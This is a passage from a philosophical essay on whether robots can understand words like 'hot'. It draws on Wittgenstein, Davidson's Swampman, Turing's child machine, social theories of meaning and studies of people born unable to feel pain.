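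Raleigh discusses Wittgenstein's example of a player piano, which reads holes in a paper roll and turns them into notes. A piano in bad condition may produce hisses and bangs instead. Saying that the holes mean whatever a piano in good condition would play is circular, because a piano is in good condition only if it plays what the holes mean. People miss this because they imagine that a machine can move only in the intended way, and forget that its parts can bend or melt. If Wittgenstein is right, we can't explain what makes 1,002 correct by reading the robot's program, because we already have to know which of the robot's movements count as running the program correctly.

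The robot's designers supply a standard for its answers. They built it to add two, so 1,004 after 1,000 is a mistake. Wittgenstein imagines a calculating machine with no designers, which comes into existence by accident. An animal walks over its keys, and it displays the product of 25 and 20. Wittgenstein doubts that the machine has calculated anything, because he thinks signs belong to mathematics only if they also have a use outside it, as numbers do when people pay bills or count eggs. The robot's designers and users do have such uses for its numbers. But their standard doesn't show that the robot understands addition, just as a slow clock is wrong by its owner's standard without having misjudged the time.

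But the pupil's standard also comes from someone else. At first, only the teacher counts 1,004 as wrong. If the pupil later makes the standard his own, this is presumably because he notices his own slips, accepts correction and complains when a shopkeeper gives him the wrong change. The bare robot can do some of this, such as withdrawing a wrong answer or pointing out that a user has skipped a number. It never has to pay for anything or share anything out, but that means it lacks dealings with the world, not company. So the argument about rules doesn't by itself show that the pupil follows the rule and the robot doesn't.

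Some readers draw a quicker argument against machine thought from Wittgenstein's remark that we say only of human beings, and what is like them, that they think. Penco reports Casey's reconstruction, which holds that machines are not sufficiently like human beings, so we can't say that machines think. Casey points out that the argument doesn't cover future machines unless we add that no machine could ever be sufficiently like us, which is hard to know in advance. Raleigh thinks Wittgenstein was open to the idea that an inorganic device might think, given the right surroundings and history.

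### A castaway who never learnt to speak

In 1954 the British philosopher A. J. Ayer imagined a Robinson Crusoe left on his island as an infant, before he has learnt to speak, and raised by a wolf. Ayer thought such a person might invent names for the plants and animals around him. He might also cut a notch in a tree every morning, having found that turtles come ashore after every thirty notches. One month they arrive after only twenty-nine, and he remembers that he slept through a morning. It seems natural to say he miscounted, although nobody was there to correct him.

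In his book, Winch accepts that Daniel Defoe's Crusoe could follow rules alone, because he grew up among people and brought their rules with him. But Winch thinks a castaway with no experience of society couldn't set up a standard for himself, because whatever seemed right to him would be right. He might think he had corrected a mistake when he had only changed his mind about when to cut a notch.

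Ayer answered that if another person tells me I have miscounted, I have to recognise her words and remember what they mean. I can ask a third person to confirm that I have understood her, but then I have to recognise his words too. At some point I must trust my own recognition, or I will never finish checking. If I may do this when I listen to other people, it is hard to see why the castaway may not do it when he looks at his notches. He has some checks, though other people give me more, and often better ones.

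Winch also argues that someone else must in principle be able to discover the rule and judge whether a person is following it correctly. The castaway seems to meet this condition, since an explorer who landed on the island could watch him for a few months and work out what the notches were for. Winch concludes that the castaway needs a society, but even if others could learn his rule, it doesn't follow that they must already share one with him.

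Wittgenstein's followers disagree about this. Malcolm, who based language on instinct, also thought that rules could exist only in a community. The philosophers Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker replied that by "a practice" Wittgenstein meant a regular way of acting, which one person can have alone.

Evolution may provide another standard of correctness that doesn't depend on society. Raleigh mentions that the American philosopher Ruth Millikan offered her theory of meaning as an answer to Wittgenstein's problem. She explains correct functioning by the history of natural selection. A heart that stops pumping is malfunctioning, whatever anyone thinks about hearts, because past hearts helped their owners survive and reproduce by pumping blood. If brain states have functions of this kind, an animal can get something wrong without belonging to a community of rule-followers. The bare robot has no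 such ancestors, so Millikan's theory doesn't directly help it, but it does weaken the claim that only a society can provide a standard of correctness.

### Davidson's triangle

The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave a different argument for the importance of other people. He asked how a thought comes to be about one thing and not another. Suppose a small child touches a pan and says "hot." The burner heats the pan, the pan heats her skin, and her nerves carry signals to her brain. All of these cause her to say "hot," so something has to explain why her word is about the pan and not her skin or nerves.

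Now suppose her mother is standing next to her. The mother also reacts to the pan and to the child's word, and the child reacts to her mother. Neither can sense the signals in the other's nerves, but the pan affects both of them. If we draw a line from each person to the causes of her reaction, the two lines meet at the pan. Davidson called this triangulation and compared it to the way people measure distance. Someone fixed to one spot can tell in which direction a tree lies, but needs a second viewpoint to work out how far away it is.

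The triangle is also supposed to explain how the child gets the idea of a mistake. She and her mother usually agree about what is hot. One day the child says "hot" and her mother says "no, it's cold, feel it". They now react differently to the same pan, so the child can begin to distinguish how things seem to her from how they are. Marcia Cavell, who wrote the introduction to Davidson's *Problems of Rationality* (2004), explains that Davidson thought a creature has no concepts unless it has the concept of error, and that only creatures that communicate with others can have the concept of objective truth. So he thought communication was necessary for thought.

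The triangle may not need a second person. A child can look at the pan from both sides, hear it hiss and feel its heat, and these experiences also have the pan as their common cause. The philosopher Tyler Burge argues in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) that perception already picks out objects at a distance. When someone carries a pan away from you, its image on your retina shrinks, but the pan doesn't seem to get smaller. Many animals perceive things this way too, without language.

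Davidson could reply that perceiving a pan isn't the same as believing something about it, because a believer has to understand that she might be wrong. This part of his argument depends most on other people, and it is open to doubt. A child who expects a hot pan and finds a cold one has made a mistake, whether or not she has the concept of a mistake. Someone who thinks a child can have beliefs before learning what a belief is won't accept that the child needs to communicate before she can think.

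### What Davidson thinks a machine would need

Davidson published two essays about thinking machines in 1990. In "Turing's Test", he notes that even a pebble could take part in Turing's game. If it gave no answers, the interrogator might mistake it for "an especially truculent woman". He then simplifies the game so that the interrogator questions a single object and has to decide whether it is thinking.

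Suppose the object answers in perfect English. Davidson agrees that this can't be an accident and that somebody's knowledge of English and of the world must be responsible, but it might be the programmer's. The programmer could understand how words connect with things, and then give the machine only rules for connecting words with other words. Its sentences would have meaning, as the sentences in a book do, but the machine wouldn't mean anything by them.

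Davidson accepts Turing's reliance on outward behaviour but thinks the test lets the interrogator observe too little of it. He therefore changes the test again, so that the interrogator can see the object being tested and how its words depend on events they can both observe. The bare robot can't take this test, because it responds only to words. The robot with a body can, and it may say "that's a dog" whenever a dog walks in.

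Davidson thinks even this isn't enough, because the programmer may have installed that response. He borrows an example from Putnam about a man who has never come across a dog, but has learnt the word "dog" from creatures that look exactly like dogs, which Davidson calls "cogs". When the man first sees a real dog, he says "that's a dog", as anyone else would, but he is mistaken, because he has learnt to use the word for cogs. Davidson concludes that what someone means depends on past dealings with things as well as present reactions, so a computer that has never experienced a dog can't mean dog by "dog".

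The other essay, "Representation and Interpretation", asks what we could take away from a person without taking away thought, and what we would have to add to a computer to provide it. Davidson thinks it doesn't matter what a thinker is made of. If he found out that Daniel Dennett was made of silicon chips, he wouldn't change his mind about Dennett's intelligence, and reconstituted orange juice would also be fine if it could work the same way. But a thinker must have learnt from causal contact with the world. (Davidson accepts that a perfect double of himself, created by lightning, would have no thoughts when it first appeared.)

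He also thinks nothing can have just one belief. A computer may tell you that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London on Tuesdays at 8:30, but it doesn't know this if it has no idea what a flight is, where Turin is or that Tuesday is a day of the week. Nor can anything really play chess unless it understands winning in general and has desires besides winning. Until a computer has enough of this background, it may represent information without believing it. Davidson sees no difficulty in principle in adding the missing facts. The bare robot can talk about flights, Turin and Tuesdays as well as an adult can, so this is only a weak objection to it.

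Davidson also denies that we could find out what a machine thinks by reading its program. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, he believed that every mental event is also a physical event, but that no strict laws connect mental descriptions to physical ones. He illustrates this with a sleepy man who is counting sheep and has forgotten the words "sheep" and "goat". The man can say that animals 3, 9, 10 and 11 belong together, but he can't state the general truth that goats have horns. In the same way, we could use a program to identify every state of a machine without learning which states are beliefs about dogs. Davidson thinks we have to find the beliefs by interpreting what the machine does and seeing whether it is largely rational by our own standards.

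Someone might know everything about a robot's program and still not know what the robot was thinking. This isn't evidence that the robot has no beliefs, because the same is true of people. Davidson points out that someone who built a copy of a person molecule by molecule might know everything about its physics and biology and still not know what it was thinking.

Davidson's argument about the Turing test has a similar limitation. It shows that an interrogator who sees only typed answers can't tell whether the robot means anything, but there might be a fact that the interrogator can't discover. Davidson rejects this possibility because he thinks nothing we couldn't interpret counts as thought. People who don't share that view can accept his argument about the test and still suppose that the bare robot might understand.

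The history that these essays require also doesn't seem to have to be social. A machine that learnt about dogs by following them round a park, with no one to teach it, would have had causal contact with dogs. To show that this machine couldn't think about dogs, Davidson needs his earlier argument that the concept of error comes from communication, so the objections to the triangle matter here too.

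### Knowledge that belongs to a community

The British sociologist Harry Collins bases a similar view on his studies of scientists at work. In the early 1970s he followed laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. None succeeded using published descriptions alone, and those that did succeed had contact with people who already had a working laser. These people evidently knew things they hadn't managed to write down, including some they weren't aware of knowing.

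In *Artificial Experts* (1990), Collins argues that much of our knowledge belongs to communities, and that individuals have it because they take part in a community's life. Computers don't take part, so he thinks they can't share this knowledge. They often seem to have it because we make up for what they lack. Suppose a man who is five feet nine uses a calculator to convert his height to centimetres for a form. It displays 175.26, but he writes 175 because he knows how precisely people give their heights. He and the calculator have produced a sensible answer together, but it is easy to give the calculator all the credit.

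Collins later distinguished balancing on a bicycle from riding one in traffic. He thinks a machine could learn to balance, because that is a matter of physics and the body. Riding in traffic also requires knowing what other road users expect, which varies between countries and changes over time. Collins thinks we can acquire and keep up such knowledge only by living among people who have it.

This may explain why many real machines need help from their users, but the bare robot doesn't need it. It would tell the man to write 175, and it could explain what drivers expect in Naples. Someone who follows Collins might answer that the robot will soon be out of date. It will if nobody talks to it, but so will a castaway. After twenty years on an island, an English sailor won't know the latest slang and may offend people with words that used to be polite, but he still understands English. So losing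 touch with a community may reduce what someone knows about its language without destroying his understanding.

Edmonds and Gershenson (2012), in *Learning, Social Intelligence and the Turing Test*, reach a related conclusion from evolution. They accept the social intelligence hypothesis, which holds that our brains evolved mainly to let us cooperate and share knowledge in groups, and that the ability to play chess is a by-product. They infer that a machine would need to learn for a long time within a human culture to pass a long enough Turing test. Its designers couldn't simply write in everything a child learns while growing up.

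They also claim that learning is fundamentally different from computation, which would give the bare robot a serious problem. Their argument uses the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a given program will ever stop when it runs on a given input. Turing proved that no program can answer this correctly in every case. Edmonds and Gershenson consider a limited number of programs and inputs, whose correct answers fit into a finite table: 1 if the program stops and 0 if it doesn't. Their argument then goes like this:

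1. A learner can start with a table of zeros, run each program for longer and longer, and change a 0 to 1 whenever a program stops.
2. Any program that stops does so after a finite time, so the table will eventually be correct, though the learner may never know that it is.
3. No program can take the size of any such table, produce the correct answers and then stop, because we could use it to solve the general halting problem.
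4. So something can be learnt that can't be computed.

The mathematics is correct, but an ordinary computer can run this learner, and so could the man in Searle's room if he had a pencil and unlimited time and paper. The argument actually separates programs that have to stop and give a final answer from programs that can keep revising their answer forever. Edmonds and Gershenson expect this objection, and reply that computation in the strict sense is defined by programs that stop. But the bare robot can follow formal rules without ever stopping, so their argument gives no reason to think that it couldn't learn.

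Edmonds and Gershenson concede that once a machine has absorbed a culture, engineers could "compile" the results into a fixed program. They think this program might do well in a short test but would fail a longer one, because it couldn't learn from the conversation. They compare it to a patient who remembers his past but can't form new memories. But a fixed program can store new information, and their own example of a learner is one that does. If the compiled program can do this too, it may have everything its predecessor gained from living among people, without having lived among them itself.

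### Whether social life is a cause of understanding or part of it

People who believe that understanding needs a social life often point out that children learn to speak from others. But what helps someone learn needn't be part of what she learns. For example, a child's crying may help her learn the word "pain", though the word doesn't mean crying. Similarly, social life may be the usual way to gain understanding but not the only possible one.

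Some things, unlike muscle, are defined partly by their cause. A burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it, so a burn from a lamp isn't a sunburn, even if no doctor can tell the difference. Davidson uses this example, and he thinks our concepts of memory and belief also have causes built into them. You can't remember the American Civil War if you were born long after it ended, however much you have read about it. If understanding is like remembering in this way, then the right history is part of what understanding is.

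But "remembers" may be a special case. If a woman wakes up with an accurate impression of a battle she never saw, we don't say that she remembers it, because it is useful to distinguish memories from lucky impressions. If she woke up able to speak Portuguese, we would probably say that she understood it once she had followed the news, argued with the neighbours and laughed at their jokes. We might think that somebody must have taught her and she had forgotten, but it would be strange to add that, if nobody had, she didn't understand the language.

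Defenders of the social view can say that she relies on a language other people made, and that she joined their practice by talking to them. That seems right, but it requires only that there are Portuguese speakers and that she can interact with them, which is less than a social upbringing. The bare robot also interacts with English speakers, though only through a keyboard.

The social view is more convincing for some words, such as "promise", than for others. Promises exist only because people hold one another to what they say. If the robot types "I promise to remind you about the pan", but nobody would blame it for forgetting and it has no standing to lose, it is doubtful that it has promised anything. But we can understand a practice without being able to take part in it. A historian can explain what a medieval vassal did when he swore loyalty to his lord, although nobody today could accept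 such an oath from her. Winch would point out that she has made and kept other promises, which help her to see what was at stake for the vassal. The robot has only what people have told it about promises, and functionalists and Wittgenstein's followers disagree about whether that is enough for it to understand them.

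## Would learning from other people change the verdict?

The robot raised among people has most of what critics say the bare robot lacks. It has a body and built-in needs, and people have spent twenty years teaching it to talk, laughing at its mistakes and telling it off. If the bare robot understands nothing because it lacks instincts or company, this one should do better. But it isn't clear whether the lessons themselves matter or are only a way of getting the right states into the machine.

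### Turing's child machine

Turing (1950) proposed teaching a machine because he thought that programming one would take too long. He expected a machine that could play his imitation game to need at most about a billion digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might write the whole program, if they threw nothing away. He reasoned that an adult mind develops from its initial state at birth through education and other experience, so he suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it.

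Turing compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". The less mechanism a machine needs at the start, the easier it should be to program. He didn't expect the first attempt to work. An experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learnt, change the design and try again. He compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will help.

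He left open how much to build into the machine. One option was a complete system of logical inference. If the teacher says "Do your homework now," the machine stores the fact that the teacher said this. It has also stored the fact that everything the teacher says is true, so it derives the instruction to do its homework. It is built to act on any instruction it has classed as well established, so it starts the homework.

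The machine would also learn from rewards and punishments. Proudfoot's *Child machines* describes an earlier design of Turing's, the "P-type" machine of 1948, whose program starts out incomplete. A "pain" signal cancels a tentative line of the program, and a "pleasure" signal makes it permanent. Turing tried to educate one, working through its program on paper because he had no suitable computer. He found the results disappointing. The machine learnt very slowly, and his method wasn't much like teaching a child.

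Rewards and punishments also carry very little information. A yes-or-no answer halves the possibilities at best, so finding one word among a thousand takes about ten answers, and a poem of 200 words could take 2,000. Turing joked that a child who had to discover the poem "Casabianca" this way, with a blow for every "no", would end up very sore. So he also wanted "unemotional" channels through which the teacher could tell the machine things. He defined the pain and pleasure signals by their effects on what the machine did next, and pointed out that these definitions didn't assume the machine had any feelings.

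Turing considered two ways of building such a machine. In 1948 he imagined replacing every part of a man with machinery, including television cameras and wheels, and letting the result "roam the countryside" to find things out for itself. Proudfoot reports that he called this probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine, but too slow and impracticable. The alternative was a brain with hardly any body, which could play chess and break codes. He doubted that it would be good at learning languages, since that seemed to depend on having senses and moving about.

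By 1950 Turing was less worried about a machine's lack of a body. He cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, as proof that education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. But Keller could still feel, taste, walk and get hungry, so her success doesn't show that a pupil can do without a body. Turing thought researchers should try two approaches. One was to start with something abstract like chess. The other was to give a machine good sense organs and teach it English by pointing at things and naming them.

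Turing thought a child machine had grown up once it changed its own instructions and made its own choices. Its teacher could then no longer take credit for what it did, just as schoolteachers don't take credit for what their former pupils discover. But he wanted to educate the machine for practical reasons, saying that education would "in practice" be essential to producing an intelligent machine in a reasonable time. If his sixty programmers had written the whole program without teaching the machine anything, it could have given the same answers, and an interrogator in his game can judge only by the answers.

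### Could a machine share our form of life?

Dreyfus thought that nobody could program the human form of life. Sunday Grève (2023), in *Artificial Forms of Life*, argues that a machine could still share it. He is answering what he calls the biological objection, that having a mind like ours requires being alive and machines aren't alive. The philosopher Thomas Fuchs defends this objection because he thinks we understand what other people say against a background of things we share with them, such as growing up, needing food and warmth, sleeping and dying.

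Sunday Grève argues that machines can probably meet the requirements for a human mind, whatever those turn out to be. He doesn't try to prove that machines can be alive or that minds can do without life. He interprets Wittgenstein's phrase "form of life" as a pattern of activity. Suppose someone points at a blue vase. Her finger moves the same way whether she is pointing at its shape or its colour, and what happens before and after determines which it is. If she has just said that she needs something to fit a narrow shelf, she is pointing at the shape. Similarly, a dog that has learnt to howl on certain occasions isn't pretending to be in pain, because its life lacks the rest of what makes up pretending. We first find such patterns in living things, but that doesn't mean only living things can have them.

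He then imagines a history in which humans and humanoid robots have always lived together, in equal numbers and at every level of society. For thousands of years nobody notices any difference between them, because nobody has ever seen a brain. Then they find out that half the population has something else in its head. Sunday Grève thinks neither group would have a good reason to deny that the other had minds, since their words "intelligent" and "conscious" had always applied to both. He adds that our own words for mental states also developed among people who knew next to nothing about brains. So it would be wrong to deny that a humanoid had a mind merely because it had no human brain.

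This argument works only if "understand" is like "jade" rather than "gold". For centuries people called two different minerals "jade" without knowing it, and they went on doing so after chemists told the two apart in the nineteenth century. But a prospector who learns that his shiny rock is iron pyrites doesn't conclude that there are two kinds of gold. He was wrong to call it gold, and he would have been wrong even if everyone in town had agreed with him. Searle would say "understand" is like "gold", because he thinks it refers to something that brains produce. The imagined history doesn't settle this, although people did judge one another's understanding for a very long time without looking inside anyone's head.

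Sunday Grève also asks what you would think if your best friend's head popped open over dinner and revealed wires, and your friend calmly began to explain. Few of us would decide that this friend had never understood anything we said. Sunday Grève thinks people who side with Searle are mostly showing a bias towards their own kind, but he admits that a biased belief can still be true. Affection can bias us too, so our loyalty to the friend isn't much better as evidence.

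His humanoids sweat, get drunk and go through puberty. He requires this much because he is asking whether a machine could have exactly the kind of mind that people have. The robot raised among people doesn't meet this standard, if only because it charges a battery instead of eating. But he thinks that some robots, such as care robots, might have forms of life that closely resemble ours. He compares this to a dog's fear, which resembles human fear without being an imperfect version of it. The raised robot's grasp of "hot" might resemble ours in the same way, though that leaves open whether the resemblance is close enough to count as understanding.

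### What makes a smile a smile

*Robots and Rule-following* is less hopeful. It argues that Wittgenstein's emphasis on history and environment implies that most future robots, and perhaps all, will not reason, use language or have concepts. In *Can a Robot Smile?*, Proudfoot (2013) examines in more detail what one robot lacked.

The American engineer Cynthia Breazeal built Kismet, a robotic head with childlike features. Its mouth turned up when someone played nicely with the robot and down when they took its toy away. One visitor put his face very close to Kismet, which drew back with a look and a sound of annoyance. He immediately rolled his chair away and apologised.

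Proudfoot distinguishes two senses of "smile". In the anatomical sense, a smile is just an arrangement of the face. An emoticon has one, and so do you when an orthodontist asks you to smile into a mirror. In the other sense, a smile also depends on the expressions and circumstances around it. Wittgenstein thought a smile had to belong to a varied, changing play of expressions, and he doubted that a face which snapped between five fixed positions could smile. The same upturned mouth is kind if someone is watching a child play and malicious if she is watching an enemy suffer. Proudfoot concludes that the robot Kismet smiled only in the anatomical sense. Its smile wasn't kind, malicious or even friendly, because it did none of the other things that kind, malicious or friendly creatures do.

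This standard may be too strict, because a newborn baby isn't kind or malicious either. Proudfoot therefore softens it for babies. Their expressions vary more than Kismet's did and occur in many more situations, so we might say that they express simple emotions. Babies also come to mean something by their expressions partly because other people treat them as if they already do. A baby's face moves, his mother takes this for a smile and smiles back, and in time he learns to smile at her.

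Engineers can program the result of this process into a robot without putting the robot through it. Researchers found that babies time their smiles to keep their mothers smiling for as long as possible while smiling as little as possible themselves. They programmed this timing into Diego-san, a robot that looks like a toddler. Nobody had taught the robot to smile by smiling back at it, but people reacted to it as they do to a baby, according to Proudfoot.

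The robot raised among people has a much stronger claim to smile than Kismet or Diego-san. After twenty years it has a polite smile and an amused one, and its friends know which is which. Proudfoot herself says there is no reason to believe that a machine could never smile. So if our worry about robots is that they lack the right history, this robot may well have it, and the doubtful case is its duplicate.

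### Searle's likely answer

Searle would probably say that the lessons, like the camera, give the man in the room only more symbols and a longer program. Turing's account of learning supports this reply. On his account, a machine's basic rules never change, because they already determine how it reacts to anything that happens to it, including teaching. Learning changes only less fundamental, temporary rules. So after twenty years the man still has his original rulebook, along with a huge stack of notes he wrote by following it, and in principle a programmer could have given him both on the first day.

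The objection that learning produces "only a longer program" is weaker than it sounds. A child's lessons reach her as vibrations in the air and slightly change the connections between her neurons, which obey the same laws of physics as before, yet nobody infers that she has learnt nothing. Searle can answer that neurons have causal powers that a stack of notes lacks. That may be true, but he has to argue for it separately, because the lessons don't make it any more likely.

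His answer also applies only to teaching that changes the program. In Harnad's model, "hot" gets part of its meaning from a physical detector, which the man can't replace by following rules. If Maria, the robot's teacher, holds its hand near one pan after another until the detector responds at the right temperature, her lesson has changed the detector, not only the man's notes.

### Learning from people and living with them

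The robot raised among people has lived with them and learnt from them, in the sense that their corrections have shaped its states. A machine could learn from people in this sense without living with them. Engineers could pay thousands of strangers to mark its answers right or wrong, which is roughly how developers use human feedback to train language models. If this machine told one of the strangers that a hot pan was cool, the only consequence would be a bad mark.

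Suppose the raised robot tells Sam, who shares a kitchen with it, that the pan is cool, and he burns his hand. He will want to know why it said so. He might excuse the robot if its sensor was dirty, but not if it couldn't be bothered to check. If this keeps happening, he will stop believing what it says about pans and may stop letting it cook, which is a loss to the robot if it wants to cook. Turing's punishment signal makes a machine less likely to repeat what it just did. Sam's complaint may have the same effect, but he is also saying that the robot ought to have checked.

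Learning from other people could matter to meaning, because telling someone that a pan is cool is partly inviting them to rely on you. The American philosopher Robert Brandom explains a sentence's meaning by its role in such exchanges, including what would justify saying it and what else the speaker is committed to by saying it. If the robot says the pan is cool and the butter then starts to smoke, it has to take the claim back or explain itself.

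On a theory like this, the robot's present dealings with people may matter more than its past. Philosophers usually distinguish two ways the mind might depend on things outside the head. According to "passive" externalism, what your thoughts are about depends partly on outside facts, such as which animals you learnt the word "dog" from. According to "active" externalism, outside things can be part of the thinking itself, as pencil and paper perhaps are when you do long division. Carter, Collin and Palermos use Brandom's work in *Semantic Inferentialism as (a Form of) Active Externalism* to argue that a theory of meaning can also be a form of active externalism.

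But understanding can't just be a matter of how other people treat you. The visitor who apologised to Kismet treated it as someone he had offended, but it wasn't offended. Conversely, suppose Sam's family suddenly started treating everything the raised robot says as noise, and stopped thanking it, blaming it and answering its questions. The robot would lose its place in the household, but it would be very odd if it also forgot what "hot" means.

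The robot's own abilities are more likely to matter: whether it can give reasons for what it says, notice when it has let someone down, and mind losing their trust. Whether it really minds depends on whether its drives are real. Living with people is probably the best way to acquire these abilities, and perhaps the only practical one. But once the robot has them, they are part of its present state, so an exact duplicate would have them too.

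### The copied robot and Swampman

Suppose the factory duplicates the robot after its twenty years of teaching, and Maria meets both machines. Both warn her about the handle of the pan and laugh at her old jokes. She can't tell which one has met her before.

If the copy understands "hot", an upbringing is only one way to gain understanding, and anything else that put a robot in the same state would work as well. If the copy doesn't understand, two machines with the same parts, program and behaviour differ in whether they understand, and nobody could detect the difference by examining them.

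Davidson was prepared to accept a difference of this kind. *On Swampkinds* (Millikan, 2014) quotes the 1987 passage in which Davidson imagines standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by pure coincidence, turns the tree into his physical replica. This "Swampman" moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference. But Davidson says it can't recognise his friends, since it "never cognized anything in the first place". He doesn't see how it could mean anything by the sounds it makes, or have any thoughts.

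According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson also held that events which can't be distinguished physically can't be distinguished mentally either. The two views are consistent if the physical facts include the past. A sunburn and a burn from a lamp, for example, can differ only in what caused them. The question is whether understanding also depends on its past.

Remembering does depend on the past in this way, so the copied robot is wrong if it says it remembers Maria shouting "hot!" at it. Strictly speaking, it doesn't recognise her either, although it greets her by name. Remembering and recognising are relations to particular events and people, but understanding the word "hot" isn't a relation to Maria or to any particular pan.

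A thinker's past can also affect what its thoughts are about without determining whether it has any thoughts. *Davidson on Turing* (2005) discusses John, who has thoughts about Bob partly because he has the right causal connection to him, and twin-John, who is connected to twin-Bob instead. Twin-John can't think about Bob, but he still has thoughts about twin-Bob. So even if the copied robot can't think about Maria until it has met her, that is no reason to say that it has no thoughts or that it doesn't know what "hot" means.

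It is also hard to say when Swampman would start to understand. After a month in Davidson's house it has drunk from dozens of cups, and it presumably means something by "cup". But hardly anything inside it has changed, since it already had everything that a month with cups usually teaches. A child who comes to understand a word can do something she couldn't do before, whereas Swampman would come to understand thousands of words without gaining any abilities. It also couldn't tell that anything had been missing. If you had come into existence by accident five minutes ago, with apparent memories of going to school, you would read this sentence exactly as you are reading it now. Davidson would have to say that you weren't thinking about anything as you read it, which is consistent but very hard to believe.

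Millikan's theory, which ties function to natural selection, has a similar problem. Swampman's heart pumps blood, but Swampman has no ancestors, so on this theory pumping isn't the heart's function. Yet if the heart stopped, a doctor would still say something had gone wrong with it. A supporter could answer that the theory is meant to explain real hearts and real thoughts, and needn't apply to something that has never existed, just as a theory of how planets form needn't apply to a planet that appears by magic. That seems fair, but then the theory doesn't show that Swampman has no thoughts, and people who want to use it against robots will need another argument.

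The copied robot differs from Swampman in an important way, because the factory made it match the original, and the original is the way it is because people taught it. If Maria had taught the original to say "hot" for cold things, the copy would say that too. Swampman matches Davidson only by coincidence, since nothing Davidson learned at school affected what the lightning bolt produced. You can still learn what your grandmother wrote from a photocopy of her letter, but not from identical marks that waves happened to leave on a beach.

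So someone who thinks that history matters can accept that the copied robot understands and still deny that Swampman does. The original robot's lessons explain why the copy speaks as it does, even though the copy never attended them. On this view, we don't have to say that identical machines differ in understanding merely because one came out of a factory. But we also have to give up the claim that a robot must live among people itself, since a second-hand history is enough.

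What the copy does after it is made may matter too. Wittgenstein asked whether someone could feel ardent love or hope for one second, whatever came before and after, and Sunday Grève thinks the answer is no. If the factory switches the copy on for a second and then scraps it, its understanding has hardly any pattern of activity to belong to. But if the copy goes to live with another family, burns their dinner and has to apologise, its life has the usual pattern except at the beginning.

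### The four positions and the five robots

People who hold the same position can differ about a particular robot, so the table gives the main exceptions along with each verdict.

| Robot | No program is enough | The right computation is enough | Instinct or a living body is needed | A shared social life is needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare robot | No. It has only its program, which can't produce meaning. | Depends on the program. A list of answers fails, but the right organisation may succeed. | No. Nothing is good or bad for it. | No. Nobody taught it, and it has no place in people's lives. |
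| Robot with a body | No. The camera only supplies more symbols. | Yes, if its program is right. Its senses also satisfy those who require contact with the world. | No. Heat can damage its hand, but it has no need to avoid damage. | No. It deals with things, but nobody corrects it. |
| Robot with drives | No, if the drives are only programmed. Possibly yes, if its materials have the causal powers of a brain. | Yes, if its program is right. It may grasp "hot" more fully than the robot with a body. | Yes, if built-in needs are enough. No, if it must also feel or be alive. | No. It has needs, as a stray cat does, but no shared practices. |
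| Robot raised among people | Same as the robot with drives. Lessons add only symbols. | Yes, if the lessons gave it the right organisation. | Same as the robot with drives, though it now has words to attach to its reactions. | Yes, if it really takes part in people's lives and can answer for what it says. |
| Copied robot | Same as the original, because it has the same materials. | Yes, if the original does. Those who require a history of learning may disagree. | Usually the same as the original, because it winces just as readily. | Disputed. No, if it needs its own upbringing. Yes, if being able to take part is enough. |

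On three of the four positions, a robot that only computes understands nothing, but all four are compatible with the robot raised among people understanding something. The remaining disagreement is about facts that another twenty years of watching the robot in the kitchen might not reveal. Searle would ask whether its materials can do what a brain does, and people who require instinct would ask whether it minds being burnt.

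The disagreement over the copied robot is mostly between people who otherwise agree. Dretske, who thinks mental states need the right history, has reason to side with Davidson against other functionalists. Followers of Wittgenstein who care about what a speaker can now do in a practice, rather than how she joined it, can side with those functionalists and accept that the copy understands. So someone who decides that a program isn't enough for understanding still has to decide whether the copy needs its own upbringing.

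## Evidence from people and animals

No known human is like the bare robot, because a baby with no drives wouldn't feed and a baby nobody looked after would die. But researchers have tested what people understand when they lack one sense or one kind of company. Everyone in these studies had some instincts and some company, so the results don't show what a person would understand without either. Many of the results also concern what people need in order to learn, which a machine might not need.

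### People who have never felt pain

A few people are born unable to feel pain. In one form of the condition, according to MedlinePlus' *Channelopathy-associated congenital insensitivity to pain*, they can tell hot from cold but can't feel a hot drink burning their tongue. Most of us learn that something is hot and that it hurts at the same moment, but these people learn only that it's hot. When it comes to heat, they are in roughly the same position as the robot with a body, though they still feel hunger, fear and grief.

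In *Is pain the price of empathy?*, Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006) asked how people born unable to feel pain judge the pain of others. *Misery and Empathy* (Neurocritic, 2006) describes the tests. The twelve patients didn't wince or pull away when the researchers pricked them, pinched them or touched them with something at 50°C. They then rated, on a scale of one to ten, how much various events would hurt, such as a mosquito bite or having a tooth drilled without a painkiller. Their ratings of other people's pain didn't differ from those of the comparison group, and they were about as likely as that group to see pain in a face.

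The patients did differ when they watched video clips of accidents, such as a gymnast falling from a bar, in which nobody's face was visible and nobody cried out. They gave lower and more varied ratings, and the clips upset them less.

Malcolm holds that "it hurts" takes the place of crying, but these patients never cried from pain. They seem to have learnt the word anyway, so a person can know a good deal about what "pain" means without having felt it. The clips are harder to interpret. Someone who has never run a marathon may underestimate how much the last few miles hurt without misunderstanding the word "hurt", and the patients may have made the same kind of mistake. Or they may have a less complete idea of pain, which is good enough only when they have a face or description to go on.

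Another result supports a moderate version of the view that understanding needs instinct. Patients who generally shared other people's emotions more also gave higher pain ratings, while the comparison group showed no such link. Perhaps the patients rely on feelings they do have in place of pain. If so, a creature can understand pain without feeling it because it can draw on fear or sadness, but a robot that only computes has neither.

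Brain scans haven't settled how the patients do it. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* (2017) summarises a follow-up study in which the insula and the cingulate cortex, two regions that respond to one's own pain, also responded when patients saw other people in pain. Some frontal regions were also active, so the patients may have been working out the other person's point of view. But the insula and cingulate may respond to anything that stands out, in which case we can learn little about pain from their activity. Marco Loggia, a pain researcher quoted in Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can’t feel mine*, points out that everyone sometimes has to imagine a pain they can't feel, as men do with menstrual pain and dog owners do with a hurt tail.

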